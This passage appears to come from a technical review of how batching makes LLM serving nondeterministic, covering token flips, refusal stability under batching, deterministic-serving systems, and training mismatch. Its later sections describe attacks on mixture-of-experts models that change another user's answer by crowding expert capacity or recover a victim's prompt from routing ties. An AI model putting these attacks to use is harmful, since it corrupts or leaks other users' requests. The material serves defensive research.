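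Chu and colleagues found near-ties using a different method. They checked where the reference run's token ranked in the batched run. For the four Llama and Qwen models, it was among the top two in 94% to 99% of flips and always among the top three. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, it was among the top two in only 70% of flips and outside the top 50 in about 10%. Those cases are hard to explain as near-ties, and Chu and colleagues didn't find their cause.

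The size of the disturbance barely depends on how many requests share the batch. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied the batch size from 2 to 64, the typical size of δ changed by only 3%. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, probably because the library added numbers in the same order for all three.

Some combinations of batch size and passage length happen to avoid the problem. With 512-token passages, batches of 8, 16 and 32 did not change any of the gaps. With 384-token passages, a batch of 32 also changed none, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at about 54% of positions. Someone who tested only 512-token passages would conclude that batching did not affect the model. A flip rate therefore means little without the batch size and text length.

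### From one flip to another answer

After a flip, the two runs have different inputs, and their logits can differ by far more than a rounding error.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a reasoning model. In one run, the next word was "know", with a probability of 49.75%, compared with 43.91% for "have". In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% compared with 46.64% for "know". The sentence then had to continue from a different verb, which could change the rest of the solution.

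The two texts may still reach the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues point out that replacing "the" with "that" does not necessarily make a correct answer wrong. Reasoning models are more likely to reach a different conclusion because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives them more near-ties and more text in which to diverge.

Measurements by Chu and colleagues in *MarginGate* suggest that a long answer is more likely to change because it has more chances to flip. They don't support the idea, proposed by Yuan and colleagues, that rounding errors also build up as the text gets longer. Chu and colleagues tracked how far the stored keys and values in the batched run were from those in the reference run. The distance stayed flat until the first flip, then jumped 41-fold for keys and 44-fold for values in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

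Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. On AIME'24, a set of 30 hard mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 gave at least two different texts for every problem. On average, the first difference among the 12 texts for a problem came after about 46 tokens.

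This model's accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, and the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, the reasoning model gave identical answers in all 12 configurations.

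These figures combine the effects of batch size, which depends on other users' requests, and the type and number of GPUs, which depend on the server that handles the request. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on A100s make it possible to look at batch size separately.

| AIME'24 accuracy, BF16 | Batch size 8 | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A100s | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
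| 4 A100s | 43.3% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

Within each row, only the batch size changes. With two A100s, increasing the batch size from 16 to 32 reduced the number of correct answers from 14 to 11. With four, increasing it from 8 to 16 raised the number of correct answers from 13 to 16. In 32-bit arithmetic, all six entries would be 43.3%.

Varying only the batch size gave standard deviations of 3.3 to 13.5 points, depending on the hardware, and varying only the hardware gave 7.2 to 12.6 points, depending on the batch size. With 30 problems and three or four runs in each comparison, these ranges are too rough to show which cause is stronger. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, both causes produced standard deviations of around one point. Yuan and colleagues don't separate the causes for answer length, so their data don't show how much of the 9,190 tokens is due to batching.

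The table shows no trend towards better or worse answers in larger batches. In a further test with random sampling, at temperature 0.7 and with 64 attempts at each problem, the same model's average accuracy stayed between 54.2% and 55.2% in all six A100 configurations. The batch affects which answer a user gets, but it doesn't seem to make the model less capable. The score from one greedy run on a small test is more like a single sample of the model's possible answers than a fixed property of the model.

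### Refusals

A flip might matter more when a model is deciding whether to refuse a harmful request. Many refusals are recognisable from their first few words, so one changed token could turn a refusal into compliance. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) brings together four studies of this question, all with greedy decoding. The first result looked alarming, but the later ones removed most of the concern.

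The first study covered 31,410 scored answers from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Its safety prompts were requests for harmful help, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, or tests for bias. Its capability prompts, included for comparison, tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. An automatic scorer labelled each answer. The label changed between batch conditions for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of capability prompts. In a smaller repeat on prompts chosen for their instability, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%.

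Batching appeared to change refusals more than three times as often as other answers, but most of that difference may have come from the scorer. The scorer relied on wording, and it sometimes changed its label when the model had only phrased the same refusal differently. A reviewer read 63 candidate flips and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which reduced the estimated rate for refusals to about 0.16%, close to the rate for capability prompts.

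The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. Overall, safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so refusals were no more fragile than other answers. Safety flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. The share of a model's answers that changed at all under batching predicted its safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.909, but the type of safety training it had received did not (p = 0.942). Of the flips with a clear direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

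This suggests that refusal flips are mostly a by-product of general instability. If batching often changes a model's wording, some of those changes will occur where the model is about equally likely to refuse or comply. This larger study also used automatic scoring, and no reviewer corrected the rates, so the comparison between safety and capability is more reliable than the rates.

The third study comes closest to testing whether the content of neighbouring prompts matters. Kadadekar kept the batch size at 8 under continuous batching, compared five mixtures of neighbouring prompts across 14,250 records, and found no overall effect. However, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 4.7 percentage points, almost 30 times the corrected flip rate from the first study, so it would have missed an effect as small as that one.

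Kadadekar could confirm from the scheduler that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. If many of the others ran separately, the test would have understated any effect of neighbouring requests.

In the third study, by contrast, 28 of the 31 flips with a clear direction were towards the unsafe answer (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 97%). The interval is probably too narrow, because the study pools flips from three conditions that used the same prompts, so one unstable prompt could supply up to three of them. The second study had far more flips, and more of them were towards the safe answer. The third study's pattern may be real for the models it tested, but 31 flips are too few to support a general claim.

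In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases from the first study whose labels had flipped, using vLLM on an H100. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped again and 25 texts changed. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode turned on, no labels or texts changed. Since the prompts, models and GPU stayed the same, this is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those 22 flips. However, 22 in 55 is not a general flip rate, because Kadadekar chose cases already known to be unstable.

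All four studies come from a single independent researcher. The estimate of 0.16% depends on one reviewer's reading of 63 answers. The first and last studies used only three small models, and none of the evidence covers very large models or models spread over many GPUs. Within those limits, the results give little reason to think that ordinary batching makes models unsafe, but they show that a safety test on single requests can miss a few answers that change on a busy server.

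### Chance neighbours and chosen ones

The other requests in each batch in these experiments were copies of the same prompt, other passages, or ordinary test questions. They are a reasonable substitute for requests from strangers on a shared server, who don't know what else is in the batch and aren't trying to affect it. But most of the experiments used a fixed batch size, while a live server changes the batch from one step to the next. A request on a live server is processed in batches of many shapes, some of which may happen not to change the result, so its output could flip more or less often than in the experiments.

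An average over chance neighbours doesn't limit the effect an attacker could have by choosing them. Finding no flips in 31,235 positions with gaps above 0.05 implies a rate below about 1 in 10,000, if the positions are independent and the neighbours are like those in the test. An unusual combination of lengths and arrival times might still produce a larger disturbance. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw the largest disturbance in float16 go from 0.086 to 0.133 when only the GPU model changed.

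If neighbouring requests affect an output only through the shape of the batch, an attacker could influence it only by changing the number, length and timing of their own requests. At most positions this would not change the chosen token, because the gap between the top two candidates is too wide. At a near-tie, it could switch the choice from one likely token to another, such as from "know" to "have". To steer an answer, the attacker would need to know where another user's near-ties were and produce the right batch shape at the right step. None of these studies tried to do that.

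They also reveal little about attacks through a neighbour's content. A batch of identical prompts can't show whether different words would have had a different effect, and the mixed-prompt test in *MarginGate* used only mathematics problems. Kadadekar varied the content, but used ordinary prompts that were not optimised to cause harm. *MarginGate* also measured only dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. In some mixture-of-experts models, a neighbour's content could affect an answer even without a near-tie.

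## What happens when the dependence is removed

A busy server differs from an idle one in many ways, so a link between batch size and changed text doesn't prove that the order of addition is the cause. Researchers can test this by fixing the order and letting the load vary. With fixed-order kernels, the Feynman prompt produced one answer instead of 80, and none of the 22 refusal labels that had flipped again on standard kernels flipped.

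Both of those tests replaced the kernels, which could have changed more than the order of addition. Other remedies keep most of the standard kernels and either fix the batch size, fix the rule that chooses a kernel, or check the tokens afterwards. In their developers' tests, these remedies also stopped the text from depending on the batch. All of them use a repeatable order of addition, either for every token or only for the tokens most likely to flip.

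A comparison between platforms supports the same conclusion. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their batching test on Metal, Apple's software for computing on its own GPUs, with the same operations and shapes that produced flips on NVIDIA hardware. The batched and single results were identical to the last bit in both 16-bit formats and at three layer widths. Apple's GPUs round numbers too, so the dependence on the batch comes from how programmers write the kernels, not from rounding alone.

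### One order of addition for every batch

Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that add numbers together. RMSNorm was the easiest. Each row always goes to a single core, which adds its numbers in the same order. This leaves most cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch takes little time anyway.

For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines compiles one kernel configuration and uses it for every shape. The tile size and tensor-core instruction stay fixed, and the kernel never splits a sum between cores, a technique called split-K. A batch of five tokens therefore goes through a tile built for many more, and the computation for the unused part of the tile is wasted. Thinking Machines put the performance loss at about 20% compared with cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger loss for a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B, where the fixed kernel peaked at 194 trillion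 operations per second and cuBLAS at 527 trillion. They attribute the gap to the fixed kernel's lack of split-K and of newer GPU features that cuBLAS uses.

Splitting is harder to remove from attention, because without it one request with a very long text would leave most of the GPU idle. Ordinary kernels set the number of splits, but the batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each split. For example, a text with 1,000 stored positions always gets three splits of 256 and one of 232.

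Cached and newly computed keys also have to go through the same arithmetic. The engine therefore writes new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, and the kernel reads them all as one sequence. In the earlier example, 80 cached keys and 48 new ones now take four blocks of 32, as 128 new keys would.

To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines had Qwen3-8B generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42. The company had not put much effort into optimising either version.

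Deterministic mode slows every request in the batch, because they all go through the same kernels. Gond and colleagues ran ten ordinary requests on SGLang and got 845 tokens per second in total. An eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931. If just one user had needed reproducible output, all eleven requests would have had to run in SGLang's deterministic mode. When they ran them that way, the total was about 415, or 56% less.

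### Checking tokens after generating them

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues published in January 2026, lets the server generate tokens as usual and checks them before the user sees them. The idea comes from speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together in one pass. In LLM-42 the same model drafts and checks the tokens, and only the order of addition differs between the two steps.

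Suppose the system checks four positions at a time. It computes the prompt separately from other requests, so the first output token is already reproducible. Ordinary batched decoding then proposes three more tokens. The verifier runs the model on all four tokens in one pass of fixed shape, which produces three tokens to compare with the proposals and one further token. If all three match, the user gets them and the extra token. If the second proposal differs, the system keeps the first, replaces the second with the verifier's token, and discards the third. Decoding then resumes from the corrected text.

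The verifier also overwrites the keys and values that ordinary decoding stored for the tokens it keeps. Without this step, rounding differences in the cache could change a later token even if all the earlier ones had matched. Each check yields at least one new token, so a request can't get stuck.

Checking more tokens in one pass takes less time per token, because each pass has to read all the weights however few tokens it checks. A check of a few tokens takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.05 milliseconds for a check of 512 tokens. But with longer windows, more work is lost after a mismatch. The server had to recompute 6.81% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46.41% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests in the same pass.

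The share of tokens that the server recomputed is evidence about the cause. The server typically recomputed less than 2% of tokens when all requests were available from the start and batch sizes were fairly stable, but more than 6% when requests arrived over time. Gond and colleagues attribute the increase to greater variation in batch size.

When one request in eleven required determinism, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 of ordinary decoding. When every request required determinism, its throughput on ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, was 6% below that of SGLang's deterministic mode. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later reported that LLM-42 reached only about 54% of that mode's throughput. Most of this change is probably because SGLang's deterministic mode had become 1.76 times as fast in the meantime.

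Most tokens would not flip, so checking all of them seems wasteful. *MarginGate*, by Chu and colleagues, runs the verifier only when the gap between the two highest logits is below a threshold. If the verifier picks a different token, the system corrects that token and its stored keys and values. Chu and colleagues set each model's threshold to the lowest tested value at which every complete answer matched the reference. The table gives the extra time compared with ordinary decoding, on one A6000 GPU with a batch size of 8.

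| Model | Steps checked by MarginGate | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.90% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.56% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.05% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.15% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.50% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

The saving almost disappears for Qwen2.5-7B, and for the reasoning model, checking everything adds less overhead than checking selectively. The prototype restarts generation after each correction, so building the method into the engine might reduce the overhead.

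MarginGate offers a weaker guarantee than LLM-42. The largest change in any logit that Chu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.91, which suggests that a gap of about twice that, 1.8, should be safe. But with a threshold of 2.0, only 98.3% of answers matched the reference, and they had to raise it to 4.0 to reach 100%. A threshold that worked on the test prompts might therefore miss a flip on others. MarginGate also doesn't change the stored numbers when the two tokens agree, so it makes the text reproducible but not every bit of the computation.

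### Fixing the shape or the choice of kernel

CORUN, the scheduler by Zhao and colleagues, keeps standard kernels and holds the shape of the work constant. It runs prompts alone and pads every decode batch to a fixed size, which was 256 requests in their tests. If 200 requests are active, dummy tokens fill the other 56 places. CORUN also ties random numbers to the request rather than to its place in the batch, so sampling at higher temperatures stays reproducible.

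For 32 requests with texts of different lengths, one decode step took 19.4 milliseconds on standard vLLM, 88.4 in its batch-invariant mode and 32.6 with CORUN. Across three large models, CORUN produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant mode of vLLM 0.25.0. But with a single active request, CORUN became slower than the batch-invariant mode once it padded the batch beyond 64 places, so it suits large offline jobs better than a chat service with changing traffic.

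DETENT lets the batch change shape but holds constant the decisions that would otherwise depend on it. An engine's selection code uses quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch to choose, for instance, how many parts to split attention into. Xin and colleagues write this code as a program whose dependencies a solver can trace. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the program has 8,076 values and 26 outputs that determine the kernel, only three of which depend on the batch. The solver finds the smallest set of values that, when held constant, cuts every path from the batch to those outputs. A tuner then picks the fastest permitted constants for the expected traffic, and the server keeps them while it runs.

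This works only if each kernel is batch-invariant once its settings are fixed, and the user has to supply such kernels. For example, Xin and colleagues rebuilt the attention kernel to use fixed-size splits. They could not tell from the source code which settings produce the same bits. On one mixture-of-experts model, 18 configurations produced identical results, but in another setup, switching between two attention tile widths changed 31 of 32 log-probabilities.

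In tests of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 GPUs, DETENT took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard engines. The engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The largest ratios came from overloaded servers, where a slower engine falls further and further behind. In two comparisons at loads each system could sustain, the deterministic modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as DETENT. DETENT's speed also depends on a prediction of its traffic. With constants tuned for chats, Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 4.17 times as long on long documents as it did with constants tuned for long documents.

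The same researchers measured how much load alone changes answers by giving Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 GSM8K problems 8 at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. On standard SGLang, the text changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33. In SGLang's deterministic mode, no text changed. DETENT gave identical text at the two higher loads. It used different constants at the lowest load, so its text could differ there for reasons unrelated to the batch. Accuracy was between 93.4% and 94.2% for all three systems, so fixing the order did not make the model noticeably better or worse at mathematics.

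### Fewer close calls

Higher precision and fine-tuning reduce the number of flips, but the arithmetic still depends on the batch. In the 32-bit test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty that produced no flips, batching still changed some of the gaps slightly. They estimate that 32-bit arithmetic needs about twice the memory and computation. The overhead can be higher in practice. In tests by Chu and colleagues, LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues that runs the linear layers in higher precision, added 133% to 374% to the running time.

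Fine-tuning can instead train the model to choose more decisively. To the usual training loss, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty add a penalty for small gaps:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − g)

where L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the next token, g is the gap between the two highest logits, m is the desired gap, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches m. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the changes that batching makes to the gap. Their reason for doubling it is that the leading logit could fall while the runner-up rises. But their measurement already captures the change in the gap, so the doubling adds a safety margin.

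An earlier version applied the penalty to the gap between the correct token and its best competitor, which made things worse. When the model ranked the correct token third or seventh, training pushed it up towards the top token and created new near-ties, and the median gap fell from 1.125 to 0.625. The final version widens the gap between the model's top two tokens, whether or not the top one is correct.

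On GSM8K, this training reduced flips by 35%, and the share of answers that changed somewhere fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. These figures agree, since 35% fewer flips over answers of about 119 tokens would lower the share to roughly 40% if flips are scattered at random. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining flips had the same median gap as before, 0.125, so the training made near-ties rarer but left the remaining ones unchanged. The experiments only covered models with up to about half a billion parameters. The method doesn't increase serving costs, but a user who needs identical answers can't rely on it alone.

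### Why the kernels are not enough

A batch-invariant kernel returns the same output only if the engine gives it the same input. The engine controls how to divide a prompt, which cached keys and values to reuse, and what to discard when memory runs short. If other users' requests fill the memory, the engine may discard part of a request's cache and recompute it later. Some of those keys and values were first computed one token at a time during decode, but the engine recomputes them together in a prefill pass. If the two methods round differently, the other requests have changed the keys and values used to generate the rest of the answer, even if every kernel is batch-invariant.

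Qin and colleagues built their engine, Vosti, around a definition that covers the whole system. If two requests have the same prompt and the same starting state for random sampling, and run on the same model and hardware setup, their logits and tokens must be identical at every position both have reached, whatever else the server was doing.

Vosti selects its kernels before serving starts, regardless of load. It reuses a block of cached keys and values only after comparing the actual tokens, because the short codes that engines use to look up blocks can be the same for different texts. It also doesn't let a request reuse a block that the server is still computing in the same step. A machine-checked proof shows that every stored key and value equals what the engine would get by recomputing that text from the start. The proof assumes how the kernels behave, and a separate tool proves that behaviour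 from their source code.

vLLM and SGLang now have deterministic modes, which Qin and colleagues tested on an H200 GPU with vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19. They ran each mode with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and one written in the Triton language. The table shows how many pairs of logits matched bit for bit when they changed the batch, how the engine divided the prompt, which phase computed a position (prefill or decode), or whether the engine used cached text.

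| Model | Deterministic mode | Batch | Chunks | Prefill or decode | Cached text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, FA3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, FA3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, FA3 | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
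| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, Triton | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, FA3 | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Triton | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |

Three of the four setups passed every test on Llama, but none passed even the batch test on Gemma. Batch invariance alone isn't enough. SGLang with Triton passed all 296 batch comparisons on Llama, yet it gave different logits almost every time a position moved between prefill and decode. Speculative decoding makes such moves because it computes several drafted positions together, while ordinary decoding computes them one by one. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch may fall outside what a mode guarantees, so it isn't necessarily a bug.

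The modes work on some larger models. In tests by Xin and colleagues, both engines' modes were batch-invariant for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s, and SGLang's mode also passed for Llama-3.1-8B on a B200, a newer GPU. But when SGLang sampled at random with a fixed seed, the output changed in all 20 tests in which one neighbouring request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which considers only the most likely tokens. It stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling. The engine probably switches the whole batch to a different sampling routine when the settings are mixed. A user who needs reproducible output should therefore test the exact combination of model, engine, hardware and sampling settings.

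Vosti matched all 5,488 pairs across seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and both engines' default modes.

### Matching the sampler and the trainer

Reproducible serving also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a serving engine (the sampler) generates answers, and a program scores them. A trainer then recomputes the probability of each token and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. On-policy methods assume the answers came from the same model that the trainer is updating. If the sampler and the trainer round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, so the assumption is false even though the weights are the same.

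Researchers measure this mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the sampler's probabilities p and the trainer's probabilities q, it is

KL = Σ_k p(k) log(p(k) / q(k))

which is zero only when the two agree on every token. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways. With no correction for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as a spike in the divergence near step 318. With importance weighting, which weights each answer by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, training went smoothly and the divergence stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. When they made the sampler and the trainer match bit for bit, the divergence was exactly zero throughout, and training was smooth without any correction.

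Xin and colleagues got a similar result with a training recipe already known to collapse in BF16. In the standard setup, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the AIME 2024 score fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With matching arithmetic, the divergence stayed at zero and the reward reached 0.843 by step 600. Each token took 1.18 times as long, and most of that time went into training.

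These experiments are good evidence that small numerical differences can ruin a training run. They are weaker evidence about the influence of neighbouring requests, because the standard setup in the second experiment also used different software for sampling and training. Those two programs could have produced different results even with an identical batch. Importance weighting also prevented the collapse at Thinking Machines, so exact agreement is one of several solutions.

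### Identical text at a different speed

A deterministic server meets the condition of non-interference if the output O includes only the text. The definition by Qin and colleagues likewise compares logits and tokens but not their arrival times. It doesn't require the answer to be what the model should have produced, or the request to finish at all, so a server that made one user wait forever because of another would still count as deterministic.

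Some remedies create new delays. In the current version of LLM-42, each verification pass briefly stops all requests in progress, including those that didn't ask for determinism. The number of rejected tokens also depends on the batches a request went through, so other users can delay an answer without changing it. CORUN runs each prompt alone, so a long prompt delays every request queued behind it. When Zhao and colleagues sent it 256 requests at once, it spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts and generated no further tokens for anyone during that time.

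Requests also continue to share memory. Vosti keeps prefix caching and guarantees that a prompt gets the same logits whether or not its beginning is cached. But the server does less work when the beginning is cached, so the first token can arrive sooner if someone else recently sent the same text.

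## When one request's content reaches another's output

If every operation in a model processes each request's rows separately, neighbouring requests can affect an answer only through the shape of the batch. But some models contain an operation that lets one request's rows affect another's, so the words of one request can change the logits of another even when every length and arrival time stays the same. Neither exact arithmetic nor batch-invariant kernels would prevent this. Developers usually add such operations to save time or memory, but an attacker can also plant one.

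### Experts with limited places

The best-studied cases involve mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. An MoE layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. If z is the token's vector, g_i(z) its score for expert i, and S the set of the k highest-scoring experts, the layer computes

MoE(z) = Σ_(i∈S) g_i(z) E_i(z)

where E_i is expert i. Many models first rescale the chosen scores so that they add up to 1. This design lets a model have a very large number of weights and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, according to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026), which also counts Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS among MoE models.

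The formula contains nothing from any other token, so plain routing of this kind keeps requests separate. But if many tokens in a batch go to the same expert, that expert has far more work than the others and may need more memory than the server has set aside. Some implementations therefore limit how many tokens each expert can process. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, define this limit, the expert capacity, as

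K = B · L · γ / N

where B is the number of requests in the batch, L the number of tokens in each, N the number of experts, and γ the average number of experts per token.

With 4 requests of 8 tokens, 8 experts and γ = 1, each expert has 4 · 8 · 1 / 8 = 4 places. There are 32 places for 32 tokens, so every token gets its preferred expert only if the tokens spread out evenly. Suppose requests A, B, C and D are in the batch in that order, and expert 3 is the first choice for two of A's tokens and one token each from B, C and D. If the layer fills places in order, expert 3 is full by the time the layer reaches D's token. If one word in A changes so that one of A's two tokens goes to expert 5 instead, D's token gets the free place and D's logits change, although the batch has the same shape.

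If a token's expert is full, the layer may send the token to another expert or drop it. A dropped token stays in the text, but its vector passes to the next layer without the expert's contribution, normally through a residual connection, which adds the MoE layer's input to its output. Developers usually consider this a small loss.

Implementations differ in how they fill the places. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), a paper on image models, describes the first-come rule as the default and proposes serving the tokens with the highest router scores first. In expert-choice routing, the layer gives each expert the K tokens in the batch that score highest for it. Every expert then processes exactly K tokens, but a token may go to several experts or none. Under any of these rules, a request's result depends partly on what the other requests contain.

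### Crowding out another request

In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) used the first-come rule to change Mixtral-8x7B's answer to another user's request. Mixtral is an open-weight model with 8 experts per layer, 2 of which process each token. It has no capacity limit by default, so they added one.

The victim's prompt, "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", was 12 tokens long. The most likely next token was "2", with a probability of 25.9%, and the second most likely was "1", with about 20%. These probabilities are low partly because this version of Mixtral was not trained to follow instructions. The batch held eight requests of 12 tokens each, 96 tokens in all. The attacker controlled seven of the requests and always placed the victim's last. Each expert had places for 38 tokens.

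The attacker started with random tokens, repeatedly replaced 35 of the 84, and kept each change that narrowed the lead of "2". At the start, one expert was processing 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's, which filled its 38 places. By the 60th attempt, the attacker's tokens occupied all 38, so the layer dropped the victim's token, and "1" became the most likely answer.

This proves that the words in one request can change another's output, but the target was easy to flip. The two logits were only about 0.26 apart, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching alone reversed the order of logits up to 0.5 apart in a small BF16 model. The search also relied on the logits for the victim's prompt, which a stranger wouldn't normally see. An attacker could prepare the tokens in advance for a common type of prompt. When Hayes and colleagues tried the same tokens on two other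 sums, one answer changed and the other stayed correct, though its probability fell by 1.5 percentage points.

The attack also depended on the size of the limit, which the paper sets at kCBT/n places per expert. Here k is the number of experts per token, B the number of requests in the batch, T the number of tokens per request, n the number of experts, and C a slack factor.

| Slack factor C | Places per expert, as a share of all tokens in the batch | Did the answer change? |
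|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | Yes |
| 1.6 | 40% | Yes |
| 2 | 50% | No |
| 2.4 | 60% | No |
| 3.2 | 80% | No |
| 4 | 100% | No |

Only the setting in the last row is guaranteed to be safe from this attack, because each expert has room for every token. In the three rows above it, the random search failed, but a better search might succeed. Hayes and colleagues expect gradient-based methods to be much more efficient.

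The attack failed when the victim's request came first in the batch. That position doesn't fully protect the request, because the layer assigns all first-choice experts before any second choices, so later requests can still take its place in its second-choice expert. Shuffling the batch at random also stopped the attack, as did choosing experts at random with probabilities proportional to their scores. Both random methods make an attack harder, but they don't separate the requests.

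In another test, the attacker tried only to keep the victim's tokens out of one expert. Each expert had 20 places. Six of the victim's 12 tokens reached the expert at first, but within 28 attempts the attacker had kept all of them out. For this test, the attacker needed to see inside the model to check which tokens the expert was processing.

### Reading a message from a tie

Yona and colleagues exploited each expert's limited capacity for tokens to recover another user's prompt. Their method requires expert-choice routing and depends on how the software breaks ties.

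A token's vector depends on the token and on everything before it in the same text. If an attacker's request begins exactly like the victim's, the two requests produce equal vectors, and therefore equal router scores, for the shared part. An attacker who knows the first few letters of the victim's message and wants the next one sends those letters followed by a guess. Other requests in the attacker's batch contain tokens that score very highly for one expert and fill all but the last of its places. The victim's next token and the guess then compete for that place.

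In this example, the victim's token has a score of 0.60 for this expert. The attacker submits the batch twice, once with the guess before the victim's message and once with it after. The table shows which token gets the last place.

| Score of the guess | Guess first in the batch | Victim first in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Guess | Guess |
| 0.50 | Victim's token | Victim's token |
| 0.60 | Guess | Victim's token |

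Changing the order makes a difference only if the scores are equal, which normally means the guess is right. The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's output, because the logits for the attacker's own request change when the guess loses its place.

The attacker then adds the confirmed letter to the known beginning and moves on to the next letter. The victim's messages were the 1,000 most common English words, split into single letters. Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of the 1,000 words in full, and 4,833 of 4,838 letters, but the conditions strongly favoured the attacker.

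| | In the experiment | On an ordinary service |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The first two layers of Mixtral, altered to use expert-choice routing | All layers, with the developer's own routing |
| Numbers | Rounded to five digits to produce ties | Full working precision |
| Possible next tokens | 27 (lowercase letters and the space) | The whole vocabulary, 32,000 tokens for Mixtral |
| Knowledge of the model | A complete local copy | Often only the output |
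| Batch | The attacker sets the order and can resubmit the victim's message at will | The server decides who shares a batch and when |

The rounding applied to the router weights according to the paper's main text, but to the attention outputs according to its list of parameters. Either way, on a normal server without this rounding, the two copies of a token could differ in their last digits and so not tie. The attack also relied on how one software library, PyTorch, orders tied tokens. On a GPU, its selection routine kept tied items in their original order only when it sorted more than 32 items, so the attacker added a long filler request to enlarge each expert's capacity. On a CPU, the order was unpredictable.

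The attack needed up to 100 queries per letter, on average, to the target model, but most of the work took place on the local copy. To distinguish a lost place in the chosen expert from other changes in the output, the attacker had to work out which experts a token had passed through. D layers of N experts give 2^(DN) combinations, which is 65,536 for two layers of eight experts and 2^256 for 32 such layers. A shortcut reduced the number to try in the experiment, but Yona and colleagues say the computation required makes the attack infeasible against real systems at present.

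Checking a complete guess takes much less work. An attacker who has a candidate for the whole message can test it with two queries to the target, using only the last token, because that token's vector reflects the entire text. The attacker can calculate the possible routes from the candidate instead of searching for them. This would be the more realistic threat where messages come from a short list of possibilities, although the attacker would still need the same control over the batch.

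### Whether current models drop tokens

Both attacks work only if the model has a capacity limit while serving users. In 2024, Hayes and colleagues wrote that many MoE models used the first-come rule with limited places in both training and deployment. Most of the evidence on more recent open-weight models suggests that they serve users without such a limit.

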